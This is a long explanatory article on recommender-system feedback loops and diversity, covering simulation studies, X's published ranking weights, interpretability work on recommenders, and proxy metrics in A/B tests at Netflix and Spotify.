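The researchers compared a popularity ranking and three kinds of personalised system with two reference points: random recommendations and an ideal system that knew everyone's tastes. They paired each user with the person the system considered most similar, and divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. For example, two people who have each watched ten films, five of them the same, score 5/15, or 0.33.

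When the researchers trained a system only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal system's level. When they retrained it at every step on data it had influenced, choices became increasingly more alike than under the ideal system, with no matching gain in value to users. The users who got the least value generally made choices most like their partners'. One explanation is that a system with a simplified model of people's tastes serves those with unusual tastes badly and steers them towards what supposedly similar users watch.

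In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from the published description, ran 400 trials of each system instead of the original ten, and got qualitatively similar results. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), from the same group, report in *Simulation as Experiment* that they had at first paired users by their true tastes instead of the system's estimate of those tastes. The two versions differed by one line of code out of hundreds, but pairing by true tastes made two of the personalised systems appear to leave people *less* alike than the ideal system did.

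Both measures are reasonable. Pairing people by the system's estimate of their tastes tests whether the system makes the people it groups together behave too similarly, while pairing them by their true tastes tests whether like-minded people find the same things, which a good system ought to help them do. Chaney and colleagues also paired people at random, and every system except the one that recommended at random still made choices more alike than the ideal system did. This result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines similar users.

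The result still depends on how the artificial users behave. Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed, so any narrowing had to come from the recommendations. Winecoff and colleagues discuss two other simulations in which consuming something changes a user's tastes or beliefs. Those users can narrow their choices on their own, and recommendations may speed this up, slow it down or prevent it. The simulations also use different measures of narrowing, so it is hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from the assumptions about users.

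### More variety for each person, less overall

Individual diversity is how varied one user's consumption is, and aggregate diversity is how varied all users' combined consumption is. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose four listeners each play a different local band ten times, and a service then persuades all four to give half their plays to the same pop star. Each listener now hears two artists instead of one, but the pop star has half of all plays.

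Fleder and Hosanagar found this pattern in a simulation with 50 consumers who initially knew about only some of the 50 products. A recommendation made consumers aware of a product and temporarily increased its appeal. The researchers measured sales concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all products sell equally and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all sales.

| What the system recommends | Gini coefficient of sales |
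|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| The favourite of similar customers | 0.81 |
| The same, with a discount for overall popularity | 0.74 |
| The five best sellers | 0.85 |
| The median seller | 0.61 |
| The worst seller | 0.45 |

With the popularity discount, the average consumer bought 1.83 different products, up from 1.67 without recommendations, but overall sales became slightly more concentrated. Consumers discovered products that were new to them but that others were already buying. Without the discount, consumers learned about more products but bought a narrower range, so recommendations don't always increase individual diversity.

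The results also depend on why people accept recommendations. The discounted system slightly reduced concentration when a recommendation only informed people about a product, without making it more tempting, or when consumers strongly preferred things they hadn't bought recently. The baseline matters just as much. Sales would become less concentrated if a shop replaced its list of five best sellers with either personalised system, but more concentrated if the shop had previously offered no suggestions.

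More recent simulations have started from real purchase and listening records. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchases and reported the same split, with individual diversity rising and collective diversity falling. Much the same team revised this conclusion a few months later in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which added listening data from the music service Last.fm and simulated two years of choices, retraining eight recommender systems every month. They varied the adoption rate, the chance that a user picks from the recommendations instead of choosing unaided.

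At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates generally had more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm. But within each simulation, individual users' consumption became less varied over time at every adoption rate. A researcher who compared only the final results could wrongly conclude that recommendations had made people's consumption more varied over time.

The narrowing occurred even when the rate was set to zero, so recommendations can't be its whole cause. The rules for unaided choice probably contributed. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40 per cent of the items they considered came from their own past favourites and another 40 per cent from items popular with everyone, so past choices fed back into later ones even without recommendations.

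The effect on collective diversity varied between systems and datasets. On the Amazon data, one system raised the Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, while changes on Last.fm were much smaller. The measure of individual diversity can be misleading because it is based on how evenly people spread their plays over the items they have consumed, so someone who plays two artists 50 times each would score as perfectly diverse. For one system on Last.fm, Barlacchi and colleagues found that the apparent gain in diversity came from people redistributing plays among music they already knew.

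### Language models as users

A newer approach replaces the simple choice formula with a language model that simulates a user. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes simulated users with a persona, a memory and a step for reflecting on past choices, and uses them to compare traditional recommender systems with ones that generate recommendations the way a language model generates text. The approach is attractive because these users can respond to titles and descriptions, but it is useful only if they respond as people would.

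In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on records of real browsing sessions and compared it with the people it was imitating. They gave each of 1,000 simulated users 20 films and asked which ones their human counterpart had interacted with. When half the films came from the person's history, the model was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When only a tenth did, its accuracy fell to 71 per cent, although answering "no" every time would have been right for 90 per cent. The model predicted people's ratings more accurately than earlier simulated users did. Another language model scored how human the sessions looked, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with real choices.

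These checks test one user at a time. A simulated user could choose the right films on its own and still be too easily influenced by what others choose, and such small errors build up in a feedback loop. Hashemi and colleagues tested for this by rerunning Music Lab with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs and gave each simulated listener a persona with preferred genres. Each listener picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. As in the original, one world showed no counts, and each of the two layouts had eight worlds.

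The models followed the crowd more than people had. On average, their recommendations moved about nine times as far from those made independently as people's did when titles were in random order, and four times as far when popular songs came first. Early leaders were also harder to displace. With the sorted list, the models' later recommendations were on average no closer to the songs' independent appeal than their earlier ones, whereas people's choices had moved closer to it in seven of eight worlds.

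With the sorted list, GPT-5 came close to the human level of herding, while the small model Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times as far from it. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark tended to herd less, so newer models may herd more like people do.

The comparison with people is only approximate. The models read lyrics and recommended songs, while people listened to music and downloaded it, and the models had to pick exactly four songs. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched experiment with people is needed to rule out these differences as the cause. Until someone runs one, a runaway hit in a simulation with language models as users could be an exaggeration of the effect.

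### Breaking the loop

One remedy is random exploration, in which the system gives some of its recommendations to randomly chosen items. In the two-song example, suppose that a fraction e of plays comes from random recommendations. Song A's chance of getting the next play becomes

(1 − e) × A's share so far + e/2

With any e above zero, both songs eventually settle at half the plays, but this can take a very long time. A song's average lead over 50 per cent shrinks in proportion to the total number of plays raised to the power −e. If e is 0.1, halving the lead takes about 1,000 times as many plays, so a song with 90 per cent of the first 100 plays would still have about 70 per cent, on average, after 100,000. If e is 0.5, its average share would fall to 70 per cent after about 400 plays. Exploration is therefore much more effective early on, for example if the service shows every new song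 a minimum number of times before ranking it.

But random recommendations are usually worse than the ranker's. If people play 12 per cent of the ranker's choices and 2 per cent of random ones, making a tenth of the recommendations random reduces plays from 12 to 11 per 100 recommendations. Random recommendations may also serve some users worse than others. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) used film and music datasets to compare models that differed in how varied their recommendations were. The benefit of more variety often levelled off or fell, and did so earlier for users with short histories.

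This is weak evidence about what people will tolerate, though. Ayiku and colleagues used historical data rather than live users, and did not assign the amount of exploration at random. One of their main measures was whether the recommendations included the item the user chose next. By this measure, recommending a song that the user would have loved but never came across counts as a failure, even though exploration is meant to find such songs.

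Another remedy, propensity correction, leaves the recommendations alone and adjusts the training data for what the system displayed. The service divides each play by the probability that the listener was shown the song. Suppose it showed song A to 900 of 1,000 listeners, chosen at random, and got 90 plays. It showed song B to the other 100 and got 20. The raw counts favour A, but the corrected ones are

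A: 90 / 0.9 = 100

B: 20 / 0.1 = 200

These are estimates of how many plays each song would have had if all 1,000 listeners had seen it, and B comes out ahead. Chaney and colleagues tried similar weighting in their simulation with repeated retraining. They report that it can raise the value users get while making their choices less alike, but they call the test preliminary and give no figures.

The corrected numbers are less reliable for songs that the system rarely displayed. If it had shown B to only 10 people and got two plays, the estimate would still be 200, but a single extra play would raise it to 300. A ranker trained on such numbers could promote songs that were merely lucky. Operators can limit the largest weights, but this brings back some of the original bias. The correction also can't help a song that nobody saw, so the system still needs some exploration. The service has to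 record the probability of each display when it happens. The correction adjusts only for whether people saw a song. If they played it because a high download count was next to its name, that influence remains in the data.

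## Evidence from published code and from inside the models

Researchers can read every rule in a simulation because they wrote the rules. The nearest equivalent for a large live service came in March 2023, when Twitter published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. Twitter, renamed X that July, has since published several newer versions. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised in 2023 that outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

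### Twitter's weights

Twitter's ranker predicted how likely a user was to respond to each post in various ways. It then combined the predictions into a score:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Twitter's ranking weights appeared in a documentation file in a companion repository, which also held the ranker's code. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a like counted half as much as a retweet. A reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the author of the original post responded to it.

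In *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it let users improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. The formula also appeared to ignore how long people lingered on a post. The Institute thought that using this signal would have promoted trashy content that people can't help looking at.

But Twitter left out the trained model, its data and many of its inputs, so outsiders could not calculate the formula's probabilities or the score of any real post.

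Some ranking rules could be read in the published code without access to the model. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) describe how the 2023 code boosted posts by authors with a blue checkmark, which the company sold by subscription. The code multiplied these posts' scores by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for everyone else. For a viewer who followed neither author, a subscriber's post could therefore outrank a non-subscriber's post that the model had scored almost twice as high.

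### Where the trail ends

Bekavac and Mayer audited a later version of the same repository, which X updated in September 2025. It has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from start to finish. They began with the finished feed and traced each decision backwards until they found its source or reached something X hadn't released. They found 13 such dead ends in the code that builds the feed.

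One example is a reply by a subscriber, scored for someone who doesn't follow the author. X's published code discards the reply if it is more than 48 hours old. A model not included in the release then predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The code combines these predictions using weights that are all zero in the published version, because X sets the real values while the system runs. It multiplies the result by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. This leaves 56 per cent of the original score, unless X has changed those values too.

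Four filters, if X has switched them on, remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. X has published the code that removes posts, but not the instructions Grok uses to label them.

The explicit boost for subscribers no longer runs in this version. The ranker instead receives the author's verification status as an input, and it may have learned to raise or lower scores based on it. In 2023 an outsider could read the size of the boost, 4, in the code. To find the equivalent number in 2025, they would have to run the missing model on the same post with and without the checkmark.

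Even the readable parts can mislead, because the update left behind old code that the new feed never calls. One leftover rule let verified authors' posts reach strangers without the usual endorsement from someone in the viewer's network. Anyone who found that rule and didn't check whether it still ran could have reported it as current policy. Bekavac and Mayer did check, but they could only trace connections within the released code, and X may run different code.

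### Working weights at last

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X withheld the weights "for security reasons" and included neither the trained model nor its data. In May, X (2026) added a small trained version of its ranker, Phoenix, that anyone could run. helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* reports that the weights withheld in January were still missing.

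The release of 13 August 2026 went much further. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that it included working weights, the code for training and running Phoenix, and the rules for hiding posts.

| Release | Weights | Ranker | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | In separate documentation | Code without a trained model | Not included |
| September 2025 | All set to zero | Not included | Not included |
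| January 2026 | Withheld | Code without a trained model | Not included |
| May 2026 | Withheld | Small trained demonstration model | Not included |
| August 2026 | Working values | Training code and scaled-down versions | Synthetic |

In August a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a link 20 and a report −234. A reply was worth ten likes, down from 27 in 2023. The system also gave a small weight to each second it expected someone to spend on a post. The Knight Institute had earlier welcomed the absence of this kind of signal. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author traced the code with the help of AI, calculates that 125 expected seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

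Users quickly divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of people who already have. Reports are on average over a thousand times less likely than likes, so they need a large weight to have any effect.

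Two invented posts show how much the probabilities matter. A viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking a cat photo and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. The same viewer has a 4 per cent chance of liking an insult, a 5 per cent chance of replying and a 0.02 per cent chance of reporting it. Counting only these actions, the scores are

photo: 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10

insult: 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.05 − 234 × 0.0002 = 0.22

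The insult still scores higher unless the chance of a report rises above about 1 in 1,400. Anyone can now do this arithmetic, but they have to make up the probabilities. Training Phoenix on the synthetic data would produce a model with the same design as X's, but its predictions would not reflect how X's users behave.

The August code does allow outsiders to reproduce the steps after scoring. If a feed already contains k posts by an author, the system multiplies the score of the next one by

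0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

so an author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third about 44 per cent. The code also explains a common complaint, that a post keeps getting reactions from followers but suddenly stops reaching anyone else. Antipov points out that some safety labels remove a post from recommendations to strangers while leaving it visible to followers.

These values soon go out of date. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's AI-assisted reading of a release from late 2026, Mick lists five successive weights for "not interested", from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the number of likes that one "not interested" cancelled fell from 86 to 79, although Mick presents the change as a growing penalty. Mick also found that the public code was missing a switch that determines whether posts fishing for replies lose credit for those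 replies.

### From named features to a history of actions

In older systems, engineers chose the ranker's inputs, called features. A feature might be the share of a user's viewing that was crime drama, or the number of times a user had liked an author's posts. Each feature had a name, and an investigator with access to the model could change one, leave the rest alone and see what happened to the score.

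X wrote in May 2026 that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". Phoenix is a transformer adapted from Grok that works from a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared. People still set the weights, the 0.75 discount and the penalty for repeated authors. Those choices remain readable, but it is not possible to read why the model predicts, for example, a 5 per cent chance of a reply.

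Streaming and video services have moved in the same direction. Netflix has trained a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, on members' viewing histories for use in its other recommendation models. Its experimental *GenPage* generates the home page one title at a time. Kuaishou's OneRec represents each video as a short series of codes and recommends videos by generating their codes, much as a language model generates words.

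These designs make it harder to inspect features one at a time. Suppose a member has watched 200 titles, 20 of them crime series, and an investigator wants to know whether a taste for crime series explains a recommendation. The old ranker had a number for that taste, which the investigator could set to zero, but the new one has only the list of titles. Deleting one crime series may change nothing, because the other 19 carry the same information. Deleting all 20 also removes several actors, a run of late-night viewing and a tenth of the member's history, so any of these could explain a change in the recommendation.

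With named features, an investigator at least knew what each input was supposed to mean, although those features overlapped too. A fan of crime drama, for example, probably also scores highly on "watches long series". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that decisions are moving beyond what even the engineers who work on these systems understand.

The change also makes accusations harder to settle. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that a preference for right-wing extremist content is now built into X's model instead of its source code. That is possible, but nobody can confirm or refute it from the source code.

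### Labelling what is inside

A trained recommender usually represents each user and title as a list of numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses the same one for several unrelated things. Researchers can try to separate these meanings with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's internal activity. Let h be the original list of numbers. The autoencoder converts it to a longer list z, and then tries to rebuild h from z:

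z = max(0, Wh + b)

rebuilt h = Vz + c

loss = squared difference between h and rebuilt h + λ × (sum of z)

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the loss small. The last term of the loss penalises activity in z, so for any one user or title nearly all of z's entries are zero. Each entry is a learned feature, and because only a few can be active at once, each tends to specialise.

Researchers then try to label the entries. If the titles that most strongly activate entry 812 are nearly all Nordic crime dramas, they might call it "Nordic crime". They can also raise or lower the entry's value, rebuild h and see whether the recommendations change.

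*From Knots to Knobs* (2026) applied this method to a type of recommender that compresses a user's record of past choices, then expands it to predict others. The researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder between the two halves. The recommender had learned only from who interacted with what, not from item descriptions, so a feature that matches a genre must reflect patterns in people's choices. They report that most features had a single recognisable meaning. They also developed a way to match features to concepts, and could steer recommendations towards a chosen concept by activating the matching features.

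Many recommenders keep separate lists of numbers for users and items, and in these systems a small error by the autoencoder can also change the ranking. Suppose a user is (1, 0), film A is (0.50, 0.90) and film B is (0.48, 0.20). The model scores each film by multiplying its numbers by the user's and adding the results, so A leads by 0.50 to 0.48. If the autoencoder rebuilds A as (0.46, 0.90) and leaves B unchanged, B comes first. An explanation based on the rebuilt numbers would then explain a ranking that the model didn't produce.

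*Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) addresses this by training the autoencoder to preserve the recommender's predictions as well as its internal numbers. The researchers tested it on several recommenders and datasets. They used the resulting features to filter content, steer a user's recommendations and promote chosen items. A control that lets a viewer ask for fewer crime titles can also let an operator promote particular titles.

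In both studies, changing features changed the recommendations. This shows that the features can influence the output, which a label alone does not show, but the labels could still be wrong. Suppose 80 of the 100 titles that most strongly activate a feature are crime dramas, but the feature doesn't respond to the other 920 crime dramas in the catalogue. "Crime" is then a poor label, and raising the feature might promote something narrower, such as one production company's programmes. A good check would test the label on titles that weren't used to choose it, and compare the effect of changing the feature with that of changing a random feature by the same amount.

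*From Knots to Knobs* and its predecessor are early work. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that most such research has been on language and vision models. Repeating the tests on X's live ranker would require the trained model.

### The ragebait problem

Fully explaining every score would still leave some patterns unexplained. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said X knew that angry replies made people see more of the posts that provoked them. X had therefore given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" on friends' posts, which he said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

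Outsiders can check part of this. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a bonus of 15 for original posts between people who follow each other. The system adds this bonus to the normal reply weight of 5, for a total of 20. If this is the change Bier meant, the boost was fourfold rather than fifteenfold.

Reading the code isn't enough to confirm the drop in ragebait, because the code was only part of the cause. X's system rewarded replies, some people wrote posts that made others angry, and enough users replied for the model to learn the pattern. In the example above, if the viewer had only a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to the insult, its score would fall from 0.22 to just below zero, and the cat photo would rank higher under the same weights.

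To explain the pattern, an investigator would need records of which posts X displayed, how people responded and how the model changed after training on those responses. They would also need to know whether authors began writing more provocative posts once such posts started to spread. To measure the effect of the fix, X could have applied the new weight to the feeds of a random half of its users and compared how much ragebait each half saw. This comparison could still miss part of the effect, because both halves would be reading posts by the same authors.

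## Experiments run by the companies: does the proxy track the goal?

Outsiders can read X's weights, but only X can run an A/B test, applying a new weight to a random half of its users and comparing the results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. The paper draws on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Netflix tests nearly every proposed change to its product, from recommendation algorithms to payment methods.

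Random assignment makes these tests the best evidence of what a change to a recommender system does. However, most of them measure another proxy, because the goal is as hard to observe in a test as in training.

### Why tests need proxies too

Suppose Netflix wants to know whether a new ranker raises monthly retention from 97 to 97.05 per cent. The gain would be valuable. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) puts the number of subscribers at over 300 million, so 0.05 percentage points would mean about 150,000 fewer cancellations a month. A common rule of thumb for the number of members needed in each group is

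n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the retention rate and d is the difference to detect. With p = 0.97 and d = 0.0005, each group needs about 1.9 million members.

The formula that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt used in 2015 would give groups about half as large, but a test of that size would miss a real difference of 0.05 points about half the time. The larger groups raise the chance of detecting it to about 80 per cent.

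Netflix could find 3.8 million members for one important test, but not for every change it wants to try. Such a test would also have to last at least a month, because members pay monthly. Sigerson and colleagues report that typical tests last between three days and three months, while platforms care about results over a quarter or a year. Companies therefore use a measure that gives results sooner and extrapolate from it.

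### Predicting retention from early signals

One way to extrapolate is with a surrogate index, the kind of early forecast that Spotify's researchers used for new podcasts. An analyst starts with members whose early behaviour and later retention are both known, and fits a model that predicts one from the other. The analyst then applies the model to everyone in a new test and compares the average prediction in the two groups. In the simplest version,

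estimated effect on retention = b₁ × change in signal 1 + b₂ × change in signal 2 + …

where each b is the difference in retention that went with a one-unit difference in that signal in the past.

The key assumption is that the change affects retention only through the measured signals. If a new home page irritates people without altering how much they watch during the test, the index will not reflect their irritation. The past link between the signals and retention must also be causal rather than the result of a shared trait such as free time. Finally, the link must still hold under the new change.

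Many of the workshop's participants doubted that these assumptions held on their own platforms. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change violates the key assumption by definition, since it keeps affecting people after the test ends.

An invented example shows how the index can fail. In a streaming service's past data, each extra hour of weekly viewing is associated with 0.2 percentage points higher retention. The service then extends autoplay to run all night. A quarter of members fall asleep while it plays and add two hours a week each, which raises average viewing by half an hour. The index predicts a 0.1-point rise in retention, from 97 to 97.1 per cent. Actual retention stays at 97 per cent, because members don't enjoy episodes they sleep through. It could even fall if people get tired of searching for where they dozed off.

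The wrong answer would also look very precise. Each member either stays or leaves, so real retention has a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points across members. If weekly viewing has a standard deviation of eight hours, the standard deviation of predicted retention is only 1.6 points. The team would then need about 4,100 members per group to detect a rise of 0.1 points with the index, compared with about 466,000 with retention itself. It could quickly get a statistically significant result in favour of a useless change. Sigerson and colleagues warn that the narrow error margins of such an index don't account for the chance that its assumptions are wrong.

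A cap on uninterrupted play would fix this index, but only if the team thought of people falling asleep.

### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days. They checked how often the prediction would have led Netflix to the same conclusion as the full 63-day measurement, across 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms.

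The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. Of the versions that the index picked as winners, 79 per cent also won at two months, meaning that they produced a statistically significant improvement. The index picked 65 per cent of all the two-month winners, and no version that turned out to be significantly harmful.

The 95 per cent agreement overstates how well the index picks winners, because most changes have no detectable effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 versions are winners at two months. The index identifies 65 of them, misses 35 and wrongly picks another 17, so it agrees with the two-month results on 948 versions. Declaring every version a failure would agree on 900.

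Missing a third of the winners may still be worthwhile, because two-week tests could let Netflix run up to four times as many experiments. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53 per cent more would make up for the missed winners, assuming that Netflix has enough additional ideas of the same quality and that their benefits add up.

The study is weaker evidence about whether the proxy tracks the goal. Zhang and colleagues showed that an outcome's values over the first 14 days are a good guide to its 63-day average. Some agreement is guaranteed, because the average includes those 14 days. Both measures are also of the same outcome, so if that outcome were daily viewing, a ranker that kept people watching things they regretted could score well on both.

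### Choosing a proxy from past tests

Companies can also use past experiments to learn which early changes tend to come before later improvements. The workshop's participants preferred this to studying members' ordinary behaviour, because random assignment removes differences such as how much free time members have. But chance differences between the groups can still mislead an analyst. Suppose a company runs 100 tests in which both groups get the same service. Whenever one group happens to include more keen viewers, it will have both more viewing and better retention. Across the 100 tests, viewing and retention will rise and fall together, as if viewing caused retention.

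One remedy is to divide each test's members into random halves, then measure the effect on viewing in one half and on retention in the other. Chance variation in one half doesn't affect the results in the other, so only real effects will tend to match.

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, describe how Netflix used 123 past tests to compare proxies. They chose tests similar to those in which Netflix would use the new proxy, such as tests of improvements to its recommendation algorithms. For each candidate rule for deciding what to launch, they estimated the total gain in the company's main long-term metric if Netflix had followed that rule. A weighted combination of several metrics did better than the existing proxy. Netflix adopted this combination and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

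This method judges a proxy by the decisions it leads to, so it doesn't require proof that the proxy causes the long-term outcome. However, the results apply only to similar changes. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading in tests of ranking. In one participant's example of Goodhart's law, activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 until a team starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Companies also stop obviously bad tests early, so they have less evidence about how well a proxy detects lasting harm.

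According to Chou's *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), as cited by Sigerson and colleagues, a large test can use a less sensitive proxy that is closer to the goal, while a small test may need a more sensitive one.

Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a reliability score for proxies:

score = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F)

C is the correlation between a change's effect on the proxy and its effect on the long-term outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of tests in which the two effects have the same sign. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user groups in which the proxy moves opposite to the overall long-term outcome. For example, viewing might rise among new members but fall among heavy viewers, which the average would not show.

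The best proxies scored 0.80 on advertising data, with a fragility rate of 13 per cent, and 0.62 on short-video data, with a fragility rate of 68 per cent. On average, they led to the same decision as the long-term outcome in 98.4 per cent of tests.

However, Amudala constructed all 80 tests from existing datasets. The first 50 are random pieces of a single advertising trial with about 14 million records, and the other 30 are simulations based on 7,176 users of a video platform. The long-term outcome favoured launching in all of the first 50 and in 29 of the other 30. A rule of launching everything would have matched the best proxies' record, and two of those proxies favoured launching in every test. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a proxy can identify a bad change.

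The fragility rate is a useful warning about averages, but it compares each group's proxy with the long-term outcome for everyone. If a change helps viewers overall but harms heavy viewers, and the proxy correctly falls for heavy viewers, they still count as a fragile group.

### When early results point the wrong way

Sigerson and colleagues collected several tests in which the early and late results had opposite signs or told different stories about quality.

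| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and risen after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranker for a random group | Views of posts were up about 0.4 per cent after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
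| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining searches | People came back less often |

In each case, the version that served people worse produced more activity at first. An operator relying on early engagement would have rejected the first two changes and kept the third.

The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare and expected them mainly after changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to raise revenue in games, and some pricing experiments. Microsoft researchers had reported in 2012 that they could not find any test in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

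These findings are compatible with Netflix's 200 tests. Most changes to a ranker may have similar effects after two weeks and two months, while the effects of changes that trade quality for activity are more likely to reverse. It is hard to know how often reversals happen. Participants suspected that published work exaggerates their frequency because reversals make interesting papers, but companies also run few tests long enough to find one.

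### What Netflix's recommendations add

Zielnicki and colleagues compared Netflix's recommender system with alternatives that the company would be unlikely to test on its members. In their model, a member either plays one title each day or plays nothing. A title's appeal depends on the member's viewing history, on chance, and on a bonus if Netflix recommends it. Netflix's random exploration helped the researchers separate the bonus from members' existing tastes.

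The researchers then replaced the recommendations in the model. One alternative was matrix factorisation, an older method that infers tastes from patterns in who watched what. Netflix had used a version of it ten years earlier.

| Alternative | Change in engagement | Change in concentration (HHI) | Change in Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
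| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Engagement here means the chance that a member plays anything on a given day. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. Four equally popular titles have an HHI of 0.25. If one has 70 per cent of viewing and the others have 10 per cent each, the HHI is 0.52. The Gini coefficient barely changes in any of the comparisons, so a researcher who used only that measure would have missed most of the change.

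In the model, Netflix's current system spreads viewing across titles almost as well as random recommendations do, and far better than the older personalised method. Aridor told Kellogg Insight that recommender systems from ten years ago may have made audiences cluster around the same titles. Older simulations might therefore be a poor guide to Netflix's current system.

Zielnicki and colleagues also examined why people are more likely to play a title when Netflix recommends it to them. They compared those people with average members who did not get the recommendation. About 51 per cent of the difference came from Netflix picking people who were already more likely to play the title. Another 42 per cent was because those people responded more strongly to the recommendation than others would have. The remaining 7 per cent was the effect of showing the title to an average member.

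The researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Netflix showed more titles from one category, such as unscripted programmes, and fewer from others. The model's predictions of how people would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with what they did. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest changes. But nobody in the experiment received a completely random home page, so the 16 per cent figure is an extrapolation. The real loss could be larger, because people would probably stop trusting random recommendations. The comparison with matrix factorisation also used a basic, untuned version instead of Netflix's old system.

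Zielnicki and colleagues avoid making precise claims about how much members benefit. They use engagement and diversity because both correlate with satisfaction and retention.

The 60-day test in which Netflix froze its algorithms for one group provides some direct evidence about quality. Aridor and colleagues found that members who received the updates watched 0.37 per cent more hours, played 1.2 per cent more distinct titles and gave 0.57 per cent more thumbs-up ratings. But the share of titles that got a thumbs-up was slightly lower, as was the share that people watched for at least 30 minutes on the first day.

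This does not necessarily mean that the recommendations got worse. Members generally rate the later titles they try lower than the first ones, and better recommendations may have persuaded them to try a few more. The updates helped people find more titles they liked, but after allowing for the extra plays, the researchers could not tell whether the typical title suited members better or worse than before.

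### Podcasts on Spotify

In April and May 2019, Spotify tested personalised podcast recommendations on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Everyone saw a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home page. For one group, a neural network chose the ten podcasts in the row, based mainly on each person's music history. The control group saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same age group, gender and country.

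Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9 per cent, from about 77 to 99 per 1,000 users. The increase came from more people trying podcasts. Those who would have tried one anyway streamed slightly fewer.

Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity by how evenly each person's listening was spread over 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. Individual diversity was 11.5 per cent lower with personalised recommendations. Aggregate diversity, which they measured by how far people's listening differed from the group's average, was 6 per cent higher.

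For example, in a hypothetical group of four, each listener at first divides their time equally between comedy and true crime. After personalisation, two listen only to comedy and two only to true crime. Each person's listening has become less varied, while the listeners have become less alike. The group's total listening is still half comedy and half true crime, so a diversity measure based on the totals would not change. This makes the result hard to compare with Netflix's, which is based on each title's share of all viewing.

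The comparison of individual diversity included only people who played a podcast. Personalisation led more people to play one, so the two sets of listeners were no longer random samples. Holtz and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate the effect on people who would have listened whichever group they were in, and again found that individual diversity fell.

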